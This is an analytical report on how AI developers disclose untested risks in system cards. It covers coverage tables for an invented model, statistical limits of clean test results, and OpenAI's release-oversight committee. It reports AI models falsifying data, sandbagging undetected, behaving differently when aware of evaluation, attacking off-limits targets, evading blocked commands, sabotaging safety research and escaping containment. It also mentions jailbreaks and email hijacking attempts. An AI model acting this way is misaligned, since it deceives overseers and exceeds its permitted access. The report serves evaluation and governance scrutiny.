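Thirty-one of Heron's cells are not fully tested. Many have the same cause, so the developer can cover them in ten entries. It rates a gap as high importance if a bad result would have changed the decision to release the model or to add a major safeguard, medium if it would only have changed how strict the existing safeguards are, and low if it would have changed neither. If Heron 2 came out on April 7, the list might read:

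| Gap | Reason | Importance | Safeguard until then | Test by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry: released version | We tested the March 3 version, which had two weeks less training | Medium | We already apply our strictest biology and chemistry filters | April 28 |
| Biology: photographs | Our testing software could not show images to the model | High | Only verified researchers can upload laboratory photographs | May 12 |
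| Chemistry: tools and safeguards | Our only chemistry test is saturated, and we tried the filter only on plainly worded requests | High | Heron 2 answers only textbook questions about toxic chemicals | June 2 |
| Nuclear and radiological: all conditions | The work needs classified access; we tested only simple refusals | Unknown | Heron 2 refuses questions about weapon design | No date; we have asked a government laboratory and will report by June 30 |
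| Manipulation: all conditions | We have no test of our own | High | Staff review accounts that produce political messages in bulk | July 14, with a simulated campaign |
| Tasks over an hour: the six other risks | Cyberattack and AI-research runs stopped at eight hours; time ran out for the rest | High | Heron 2 stops every task after eight hours | June 16 |
| Other languages: biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, loss of control, hijacking | Nearly all our tests are in English | Medium | Software translates requests into English before the filters check them | May 26 |
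| Loss of control: tools and safeguards | Our simulated tools looked fake, and the model often said so | High | A monitor checks every session with tools, and staff can stop it | June 16 |
| Hijacking: calendar | We added the calendar tool after testing ended | Medium | The calendar stays switched off | April 28 |
| AI research: other languages and safeguards | Neither is likely to change our conclusion | Low | None | No test planned |

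The calendar entry has the most reliable interim safeguard, because the untested feature is switched off. The eight-hour limit works less well. It keeps users within the range that the developer tested for cyberattacks and AI research, but nobody has tested for the other four risks beyond an hour. The developer could impose a one-hour limit instead, though customers with long coding jobs would probably object.

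If an entry has no test date, the developer should state when it will next report on it, as in the nuclear entry. If a test date passes without a test, the developer should leave the entry on the list and add the new date beside the old one.

### What a clean result leaves open

Even the nine "tested" cells leave some risk. If Heron 2 completes 500 independent runs of the hijacking test without failing, its true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of n clean runs in a row. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 500 runs the bound is 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million clean runs.

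GPT-6 Astra's card has several clean results of this kind. For example, OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of "0.00%" for dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, in a test with misleading hints. The test had 151 tasks, so the upper bound on the true rate is about 2%, which is far less precise than the two decimal places suggest.

The bound also depends on whether the attempts were independent. In another test of dots, an attacking model made 2,638 valid attempts to hijack the agent by email, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the bound on the success rate would be about 0.11%. But they came from 100 chains, in each of which the attacker kept refining one email, so attempts in the same chain were probably similar. If each chain counts as a single run, the bound rises to 3%. The fair figure is likely between the two, and a careful report would give both the number of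 attempts and the number of chains.

Small tests can easily miss rare behavior. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo ran GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times, which was enough because that model falsified data in 36 of those runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness undermines this assumption. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. If Heron did so at the same rate and its developer excluded those runs, 500 clean runs would shrink to 247 and the bound would double to 1.2%. Even 1.2% may be too low, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Apollo concluded that, with this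 much awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it could attack targets outside the exercise, and the model often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the setting was fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence about real behavior. The developer therefore needs to measure both how often awareness occurs and how it changes what the model does. This is the main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude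 Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

Sandbagging creates a similar problem for tests of ability. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. A developer in this position should put the problem at the top of its list, because it could affect every row that relies on a low score.

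Unrepresentative tests weaken the bound even when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 after the institute changed the wording to rule out access more explicitly. A developer that had tested only the clearer wording would have calculated a low failure rate that didn't apply to the many customers who write vague instructions.

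Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs that make the model fail and try repeatedly. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hijacking attempts through outside content. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that, with 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time. The two tests differ in more than the number of attempts, but the second figure is probably the better guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

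When a test finds no failures, the report should state the number of independent runs, the upper bound on the failure rate and the test conditions. Heron's entry might read "no failures in 500 independent runs in English with simulated email; 95% upper bound 0.6% under these conditions".

### How openly current reports state their gaps

OpenAI states many of the gaps in Astra's testing quite plainly, but it doesn't list them in one place, so a reader has to go through the whole card to find them all. The limits on the UK institute's work appear in the sections on alignment and monitorability. The saturated biology tests come much later, and an introduction to other results mentions that communication between agents was not measured.

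Few of these limits appear in the short version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary, includes one of the most uncomfortable findings, that Astra can sandbag without detection in adversarial tests. It doesn't mention the institute's unfinished tests, Apollo's three days, the saturated biology tests or the fact that capability results are a lower bound. Most customers and journalists will read no more than the summary, which has room for a ten-line list of what was not tested.

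A coverage table with separate rows for biology and chemistry would also reveal a gap that is easy to miss in the full card. OpenAI gives the two risks a single rating, but all ten capability tests it describes under that heading concern biology. OpenAI says it focused on biology because biological threats could be more severe, and its safeguards do cover chemical weapons.

Anthropic's recent documents also state some limits. Anthropic says it tested Opus 5.5's behavior as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in the product. This is the right choice for learning about the model itself, but the results don't show how safe the finished product is. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 begins by noting that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR adds that it had API (programming interface) access to the model and some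 information from the company, and refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more. Few evaluators describe their own limits this clearly, and a developer could copy the note almost directly into a list of gaps.

### Whether the list helps attackers

If Heron's developer announces that it has barely tested its filters in other languages, an attacker knows what to try first. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI withheld the details of its safeguards. It also withheld the names of products in which Astra had found new security flaws, because some of the flaws might still be unpatched.

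The objection is much stronger for some entries than for others. Gaps in capability tests give an attacker very little. Somebody who wants help growing a virus can find out what the model knows by asking it, and gains nothing from learning that the developer ran out of time for a test. Gaps in safeguard tests are more sensitive because they show where a defense may be weak. Attackers could find many of these weak points by trial and error, but that takes time and can get their accounts banned, so a public list would save them some work.

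Perhaps three of Heron's ten entries would help an attacker: laboratory photographs, the chemistry filter and other languages. The developer can remove most of their usefulness to an attacker by putting the interim safeguard in place before it publishes the list. For example, once unverified users can't upload laboratory photographs, an attacker gains little from knowing that nobody tested the model on them.

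For what remains, the developer can write two versions. Regulators and external evaluators get the full list, including, for example, the languages in which the filter did worst. The public version keeps every entry but describes the sensitive ones more broadly, in this case as "other languages". This suits the European system, which has a separate report for the AI Office. In California and New York, a developer would probably have to offer officials the full list voluntarily.

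A company could abuse this arrangement to hide gaps that are merely embarrassing. To prevent that, it should have to tell an outside evaluator how each withheld detail would help an attacker, and set a date for publishing that detail, such as the day a fix is ready. The evaluator can then publicly confirm that every gap on the full list also appears on the short one. With these precautions, the objection justifies vague wording in a few entries but is a poor reason to publish no list.

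### Risks that nobody has thought of

The table can list only tests that somebody has thought of. Several tests in Astra's card exist only because something had already gone wrong. OpenAI built its test of whether a model attacks off-limits systems during hacking exercises after the Hugging Face break-in. The UK institute based its new test on recent cases in which models attacked real open-source projects. A table drawn up a year earlier might well have omitted both.

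No list can name a risk like this in advance, but the developer can describe how hard it looked for such risks. The list could end with a short note on open-ended testing, in which people use the model with no set task and report anything strange. The note should give the number of hours, the testers' backgrounds and any findings that didn't fit an existing row. The UK institute warned that its tests of Astra covered only a small range of undesired behaviors and might miss others, and the same warning applies to a table with eight rows.

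Readers can roughly gauge the problem from how many rows the developer has added since its last model and how it learned of them. Suppose Heron 1's table had six rows, and the developer added the other two in Heron 2's table after incidents with real users. Readers should then expect Heron 2's table to be missing something too. If the developer's own testers had found both, readers would have a little more reason to trust the search.

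When a new risk turns up, the developer should add a row for every model that people still use, including older ones, with every cell initially marked "not tested".

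## How to check a published report for omissions

An outside reader can rebuild a rough version of a developer's unpublished table of what it tested from four public documents: the release report, the report on the previous model, the company's safety framework and its current list of products. The checks below start with the quickest. If a report fails either of the first two, the others hardly matter, because the report covers the wrong model.

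### Was there a report at launch?

The reader should compare the date of the report with the date when people outside the company could first use the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model and so would not get one. The explanation has some merit, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models with their own cards. But it lets the developer alone decide what counts as frontier, and readers have no test results they could use to challenge that decision.

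Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first model card about three weeks later. Google had called the early version experimental, but the public could already use it, so the label made little difference to the risk. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks later.

Delays like these would now probably break California's law, which requires developers to publish the report by the time they release a covered model. But developers rarely reveal how much computing power they used in training, so an outsider may not know whether the law covers a particular model. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026, the day it announced the model.

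A report on one product can also make it easy to miss that another has none. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking together with GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive product for hard tasks. The system card covered only Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, found no public safety tests of Pro, though OpenAI may have run some internally. They had noticed the pattern by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did so well that they looked for official safety results to compare with and found none.

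They later corrected their post. Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that produces several answers and picks the best. A commenter suggested that OpenAI sees no need to test such a product separately, because its tests of the underlying model should already account for malicious users who build similar software. This is reasonable if those tests used as much computing time as such software would. For GPT-5, however, OpenAI also ran its biology tests on the Pro version, because the extra computing can raise scores and the model was close to the High threshold.

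In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offers some subscribers a product called GPT-6 Astra Pro. The change log of Astra's card lists new appendices for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots, but none for Astra Pro.

### Is the tested version the released one?

OpenAI's card for o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, is the best-known example of a mismatch between the model tested and the model released. On several of the card's tests, o1 did worse than o1-preview, the early version it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon then explained that the company had run the tests for dangerous abilities on an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that was worse at following instructions. The blogger thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had still labelled the results simply as o1's. He asked the company which results applied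 to the released model, and had no substantive answer two days later.

In defence, Roon said that OpenAI had to write many cards because progress was so fast, and that these tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous rather than to show its full ability. The second point works against OpenAI, because low scores from a weaker copy don't show that the released model isn't dangerous.

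A new model that scores below its predecessor is a warning sign. The developer may have tested an early copy, the model may have refused to answer, or the testers may not have tried very hard. Phrases such as "near-final" and "representative" are also worth looking for. OpenAI uses both for the copy of Astra that Apollo Research tested, but doesn't explain what made that copy representative. Its labels are still better than they were for o1. For example, it now marks which biology results come from a version that almost never refuses.

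The figures for older models need the same care, because OpenAI warns that they may come from later versions of those models and so can differ from the figures it published at launch.

One model can also behave differently in two products. Grok 4 scored 60% on a virology test through xAI's programming interface and 71% on its website. xAI's model card has no website results for hijacking, cyberattacks or persuasion, and a reader can't assume they would match the programming interface's results, given the 11-point difference in virology.

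### Does the report cover the company's own list of risks?

A reader can check a report for omissions by listing every risk in the company's safety framework and looking for a named test, a result and a conclusion for each one. A statement that the company "assessed" a risk isn't enough. Meta, for instance, said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people attack with biological or chemical weapons, but didn't describe the tests' methods or scope.

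Some omissions are easy to find because the developer admits them. xAI's card lists radiological and nuclear weapons among the dangers that Grok's safeguards should address, but says the company doesn't evaluate Grok's abilities in those areas. It gives three reasons: governments restrict the relevant information, so models are unlikely to learn it; governments also monitor the raw materials; and Grok has instructions to refuse such requests. A reader may doubt the first reason, since a capable model might work out some of what it hasn't read, but at least there is an argument to dispute. The gap in chemistry is less obvious because xAI did test Grok's knowledge of chemical weapons, but with only one benchmark.

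The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has done part of this check for eight companies. A table in the late-2025 edition of its AI Safety Index lists the tests that each company reported for a leading model:

| Risk | Companies that reported tests | Companies that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
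| Deception and other misaligned behavior | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |

Even the companies that appear in all three rows had gaps. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is well over 100 pages long, yet the company did no chemical weapons tests on that model, either internally or through outsiders.

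### Which tests have disappeared?

This check requires the report on the previous model. The reader lists its tests and crosses off each one that appears again. Anything left over should have an explanation. Developers often have good reasons to drop a test, and OpenAI gives its reasons in Astra's card:

| Dropped test | Subject | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench | Cyberattacks | Saturated |
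| VulnLMP | Cyberattacks | Replaced by newer benchmarks and expert assessments |
| "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" | Hijacking | Saturated |
| Hard-negative protein binding | Biological design | The name of a setting gave away how many answers were right |
| DNA sequence design | Biological design | Scores depended on another model's predictions, not on laboratory results |

OpenAI ran the two biology tests it was retiring one last time and published the scores next to those from the tests that replaced them. This is the best way to retire a test, because readers can see whether the developer dropped it just as the results became worrying. Neither result came near the old danger threshold. But Astra scored 0% on protein binding, compared with 7.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI doesn't explain the drop.

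A test can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI reports in the main text that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs. An appendix from later in September, after OpenAI had updated the test, gives 7.3% for the same model. Anyone tracking progress across reports should compare only figures from the same version of a test.

Companies can stop disclosing other kinds of information too. The Norwegian research center Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination but still disclosed more about it than the other two companies.

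Simula also found bad results that Anthropic had published in the card beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting hijacking and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem industry-wide. Readers can check for this by finding every score in the tables that got worse and seeing whether the summary mentions it.

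### Can anyone reproduce the results?

Outsiders often can't check a published report for omissions. Simula found that several of Anthropic's strongest results depended on internal test software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. An outsider who got a lower score than Anthropic would have trouble telling whether Anthropic's figure was too high or the safeguard had lowered their own.

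The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard set. Both figures are correct, but a customer who sees only the higher one may expect too much from the model.

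When outsiders can't rerun a test, readers need enough detail to judge it from the report. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's card doesn't give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test, on which the model's error rate was 4.2%. The margin of error on that figure would be about four percentage points either way with 100 questions, but about 0.4 with 10,000.

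Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked for this kind of detail systematically. They applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the authors scored the report separately. All three then discussed the disagreements, decided a few by majority vote, and sent their reasoning to the companies for comment.

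The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved a lot by copying the others. None met the other seven, which included providing a sample question, a full account of elicitation and the evidence that would change the developer's conclusion.

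A missing comparison can mislead a reader. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart shows a model somewhat better than the last one. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which favors the model in that comparison.

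The other example is a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, so o3 appeared to be no better. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could hardly have known to use the harder version, because SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out.

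Some of this has since improved. In Astra's card, OpenAI uses SecureBio's preferred version and gives the number of questions and an expert score for all four of its biology tests at the High level. The card doesn't give the number of questions for the hallucination test, so a reader has to check each test separately.

### What could external evaluators do?

External evaluators' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. The reader should check whether the report includes how long the testing lasted, which version was tested, what the evaluators could see and who controlled the final text.

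According to Astra's card, Apollo Research could see the model's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing, compared with the EU Code's 20 business days. Apollo also had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI does publish how long Apollo had, but not the length of SecureBio's biology tests or Irregular's cybersecurity tests.

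Evaluators may also run out of time to check a repair. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that the institute could not verify the final version itself. A report that mentions the discovery and the repair can easily make readers think the same people checked both.

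For Astra, four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They had better access than an ordinary attacker, including being told which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't name the companies in its account, so outsiders can't ask them how long they had to test or whether they agree with the summary.

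Freedom to publish is the hardest of these to judge from a report, because most release reports have nothing like METR's note on Anthropic's right to edit its text. The reader can look for a separate publication by the evaluator and compare it with the developer's summary, checking especially for limitations that appear in only one. If the evaluator has published nothing, the summary is best treated as the developer's own account.

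### Did the developer record later corrections?

Reports change after publication, so a copy downloaded in December may differ from the one published in September. Astra's card begins with a change log, which has six entries for its first month. Some are additions, such as the appendix on dots, while others affect how to read the original results. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded its warning that a test without failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings. On the same day, it removed a chart about how often models think about being graded, saying the removal would reduce confusion.

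On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, which tests medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The corrected scores are 64.7 on the version for clinicians, 58.3 on the main test, 36.6 on its hardest questions and 95.5 on a version called Consensus. OpenAI put a dated note in the change log and above the scores, so readers who skip the log will still see it.

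Neither note gives the old scores or describes the mistake, so a reader can't tell from the card alone how large the correction was or whether it made Astra look better or worse. The launch announcement lists 63.4 for the clinicians' version, which may be the uncorrected score or may come from different settings.

A correction should include the date, the old and new figures, the cause, and whether any conclusion changed. For Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, an entry might read:

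> April 20: We changed the average virology score from 41% to 43%. In all five runs, our software had cut off some long answers before grading. We have regraded those answers. The score was already above our 35% threshold, so the safeguards stay the same. The old figure remains in the table, crossed out.

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra had no such record. Forlini compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed within hours, without notice. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The reported score of Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83% by the next day, and was 87.8% again in a later version.

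OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and that it made the fixes so the figures would be its best estimates. Not every change favored Astra, since two Anthropic models' scores rose on a health test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising because developers are often still adjusting the model and the test settings in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. Until they do, a reader who plans to rely on a report should save a copy on launch day.

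### What an index score can't show

Going through all these checks can take a day or more per report. Published rankings are quicker to use, but they also cover other topics. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data and computing as well as risks. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had revised their questions, so the drop doesn't only reflect greater secrecy. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on safety practices more broadly, and none got better than a C+ in the late-2025 edition.

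These indexes are good for identifying companies that publish very little, but much less useful for judging a particular model. IBM's high score means that it discloses more about its models than other companies do, not that its models are safer. A company can also raise its score by describing its existing tests at greater length, without running new ones. Since companies now release major models every few months, an annual index often describes models they have already replaced.

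Adding up points is also a problem because some omissions matter far more than others. Suppose a report fully meets 22 of 23 equally weighted criteria and fails only the one on naming the exact version tested. It would score 96%, even if many of the results came from a different version of the model, as with o1.

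## Committees with power over releases at AI companies

Of the five developers compared here, only OpenAI has published rules that give a body outside management the power to stop a particular release. Executives make that decision at the other four. Any company's board can order its chief executive to hold a model back, but directors may not know that a launch is close or what the tests found. A release committee is supposed to get that information as part of its job.

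### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At first, OpenAI's committee could only make recommendations to the full board. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, it had nine members: four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees who ran areas such as preparedness, alignment and security. After another director, the retired general Paul Nakasone, joined in June, six of the ten members worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

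That review led to an independent committee, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September 2024. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Nakasone, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the five employees were no longer on it. Together with the full board, the committee now had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

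Its powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI's nonprofit parent moved the business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a stated public mission but can also make profits for shareholders. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California and Delaware could have objected. Both agreed not to, in return for a long list of commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) put them in a signed memorandum, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar ones. Several concern the committee:

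- It belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and not to the company.
- It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
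- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

The power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow is especially useful when the evaluations have gaps. A model can pass every test in the company's framework because the framework left out one it would have failed. A committee limited to enforcing the framework would have no grounds to object, but this one can ask for the missing test and stop the launch until it has the result.

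The approval right could be even stronger, because a committee that must approve a release can wait until it has seen enough, instead of having to spot a problem in time to halt it. However, the memorandum doesn't specify which actions need approval. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers at two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. OpenAI also hasn't released the September 2024 board resolution that originally set out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every major launch needs the committee's consent or can go ahead if the committee doesn't object.

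The California agreement has some legal force. A state court in San Francisco can settle disputes about it, and neither side can end it alone. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't expressly let him block it.

### Who sits on the committee

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, according to an announcement on the OpenAI Foundation's website. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The announcement names only Christiano and Kolter as members. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have all stayed, the committee now has five members.

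Christiano is unlikely to approve releases automatically. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), posted the day he announced his new role, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify.

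None of the five works for OpenAI's management, but the committee is less independent of the company than this suggests, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only one who didn't. A director with both roles may approve a product plan or revenue target at one meeting and then have to decide at another whether to delay the model it depends on. The rule about considering only the mission is meant to deal with this conflict. The agreement also requires such directors to take annual training on their duties, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

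Both states required that, within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation have a second director who serves only on its board. Delaware requires at least two directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet this condition because he is only a non-voting observer on that board. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) besides the chair. Read strictly, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. A regulator would probably accept him anyway, since he serves the same purpose.

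### What the committee learns and what it publishes

Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after launch, and it has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can demand further reports from management.

These are good sources of information, but the published rules set no minimum time between the briefing and the launch, so the committee could in principle get the test results the night before. The rules also don't define "major release", so a product such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no safety tests of its own in OpenAI's system card, might not count as one.

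The members also have other jobs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation could have such staff, because the company must provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree about what is reasonable. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization", although the Foundation's committee can halt the company's releases.

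The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on what OpenAI's employees and managers tell it. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote directly to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out, and the three dispute its account. Whoever is right about the firings, a committee that relies on staff for information has reason to worry if they are less willing to talk.

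The committee's decisions are mostly secret. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), published in late 2025, Kolter said that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. The answer became public only because of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company and Altman. Kolter testified at the trial, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

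Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, but it is limited because he didn't give the models, dates or reasons in the passages quoted. He also spoke of requests, while the agreements let the committee require a delay. The difference doesn't matter as long as management agrees to every request, and no refusal is publicly known.

### How the committee fits with the Safety Advisory Group

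At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, management decides, and the Safety and Security Committee can intervene. The advisory group is internal and much closer to the daily work than the committee. It decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when this is unclear, and it approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. Under the framework, the group's members serve one-year terms, which management can renew. The chair makes the final decision when the group needs one, and the role is meant to rotate.

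These rules keep the group well informed but not very independent. A member who has just argued against a profitable launch can serve another year only if the people who wanted the launch approve. Rotating the chair keeps any one person from controlling the group for long, but a new chair has less experience of past disputes.

If the chief executive approves a model's release against the group's advice, the committee can stop the launch, provided it knows about the disagreement. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the committee that management has overruled the group. The committee would find out if it asked for the group's recommendation before every launch, but might not if it relied on management's briefing.

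The framework is also out of date, because it came out six months before the agreements with the attorneys general and doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. In September 2024, OpenAI planned an integrated safety framework for launches that the committee would approve. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group reviews changes to the framework and management decides on them. The framework doesn't list approval by the committee as a step.

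The advisory group's role has a weaker legal basis than the committee's. OpenAI can face penalties in California if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, but Not For Private Gain notes that this framework omits the group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That may be true in practice, but management can change the group's role by changing the Preparedness Framework.

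OpenAI's rewrite of the framework doesn't appear to have changed any of this so far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards and more computing power for research into how models reason, but no new division of authority. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating under the existing framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The company was still working on a framework to codify this. If that framework requires somebody to approve the documentation, the choice of approver could matter as much as the release decision, because a model can cause trouble long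 before anyone proposes to release it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, but Not For Private Gain traces the problem to models that had gained unauthorized internet access during training.

### The Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's early models also went before a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review models before either OpenAI or its main investor, Microsoft, released them. The board was never independent, because its members came from the two companies that wanted to sell the product, but it gave each company a chance to object to the other's plans. Most of what outsiders know about the board comes from two cases in which someone allegedly bypassed it.

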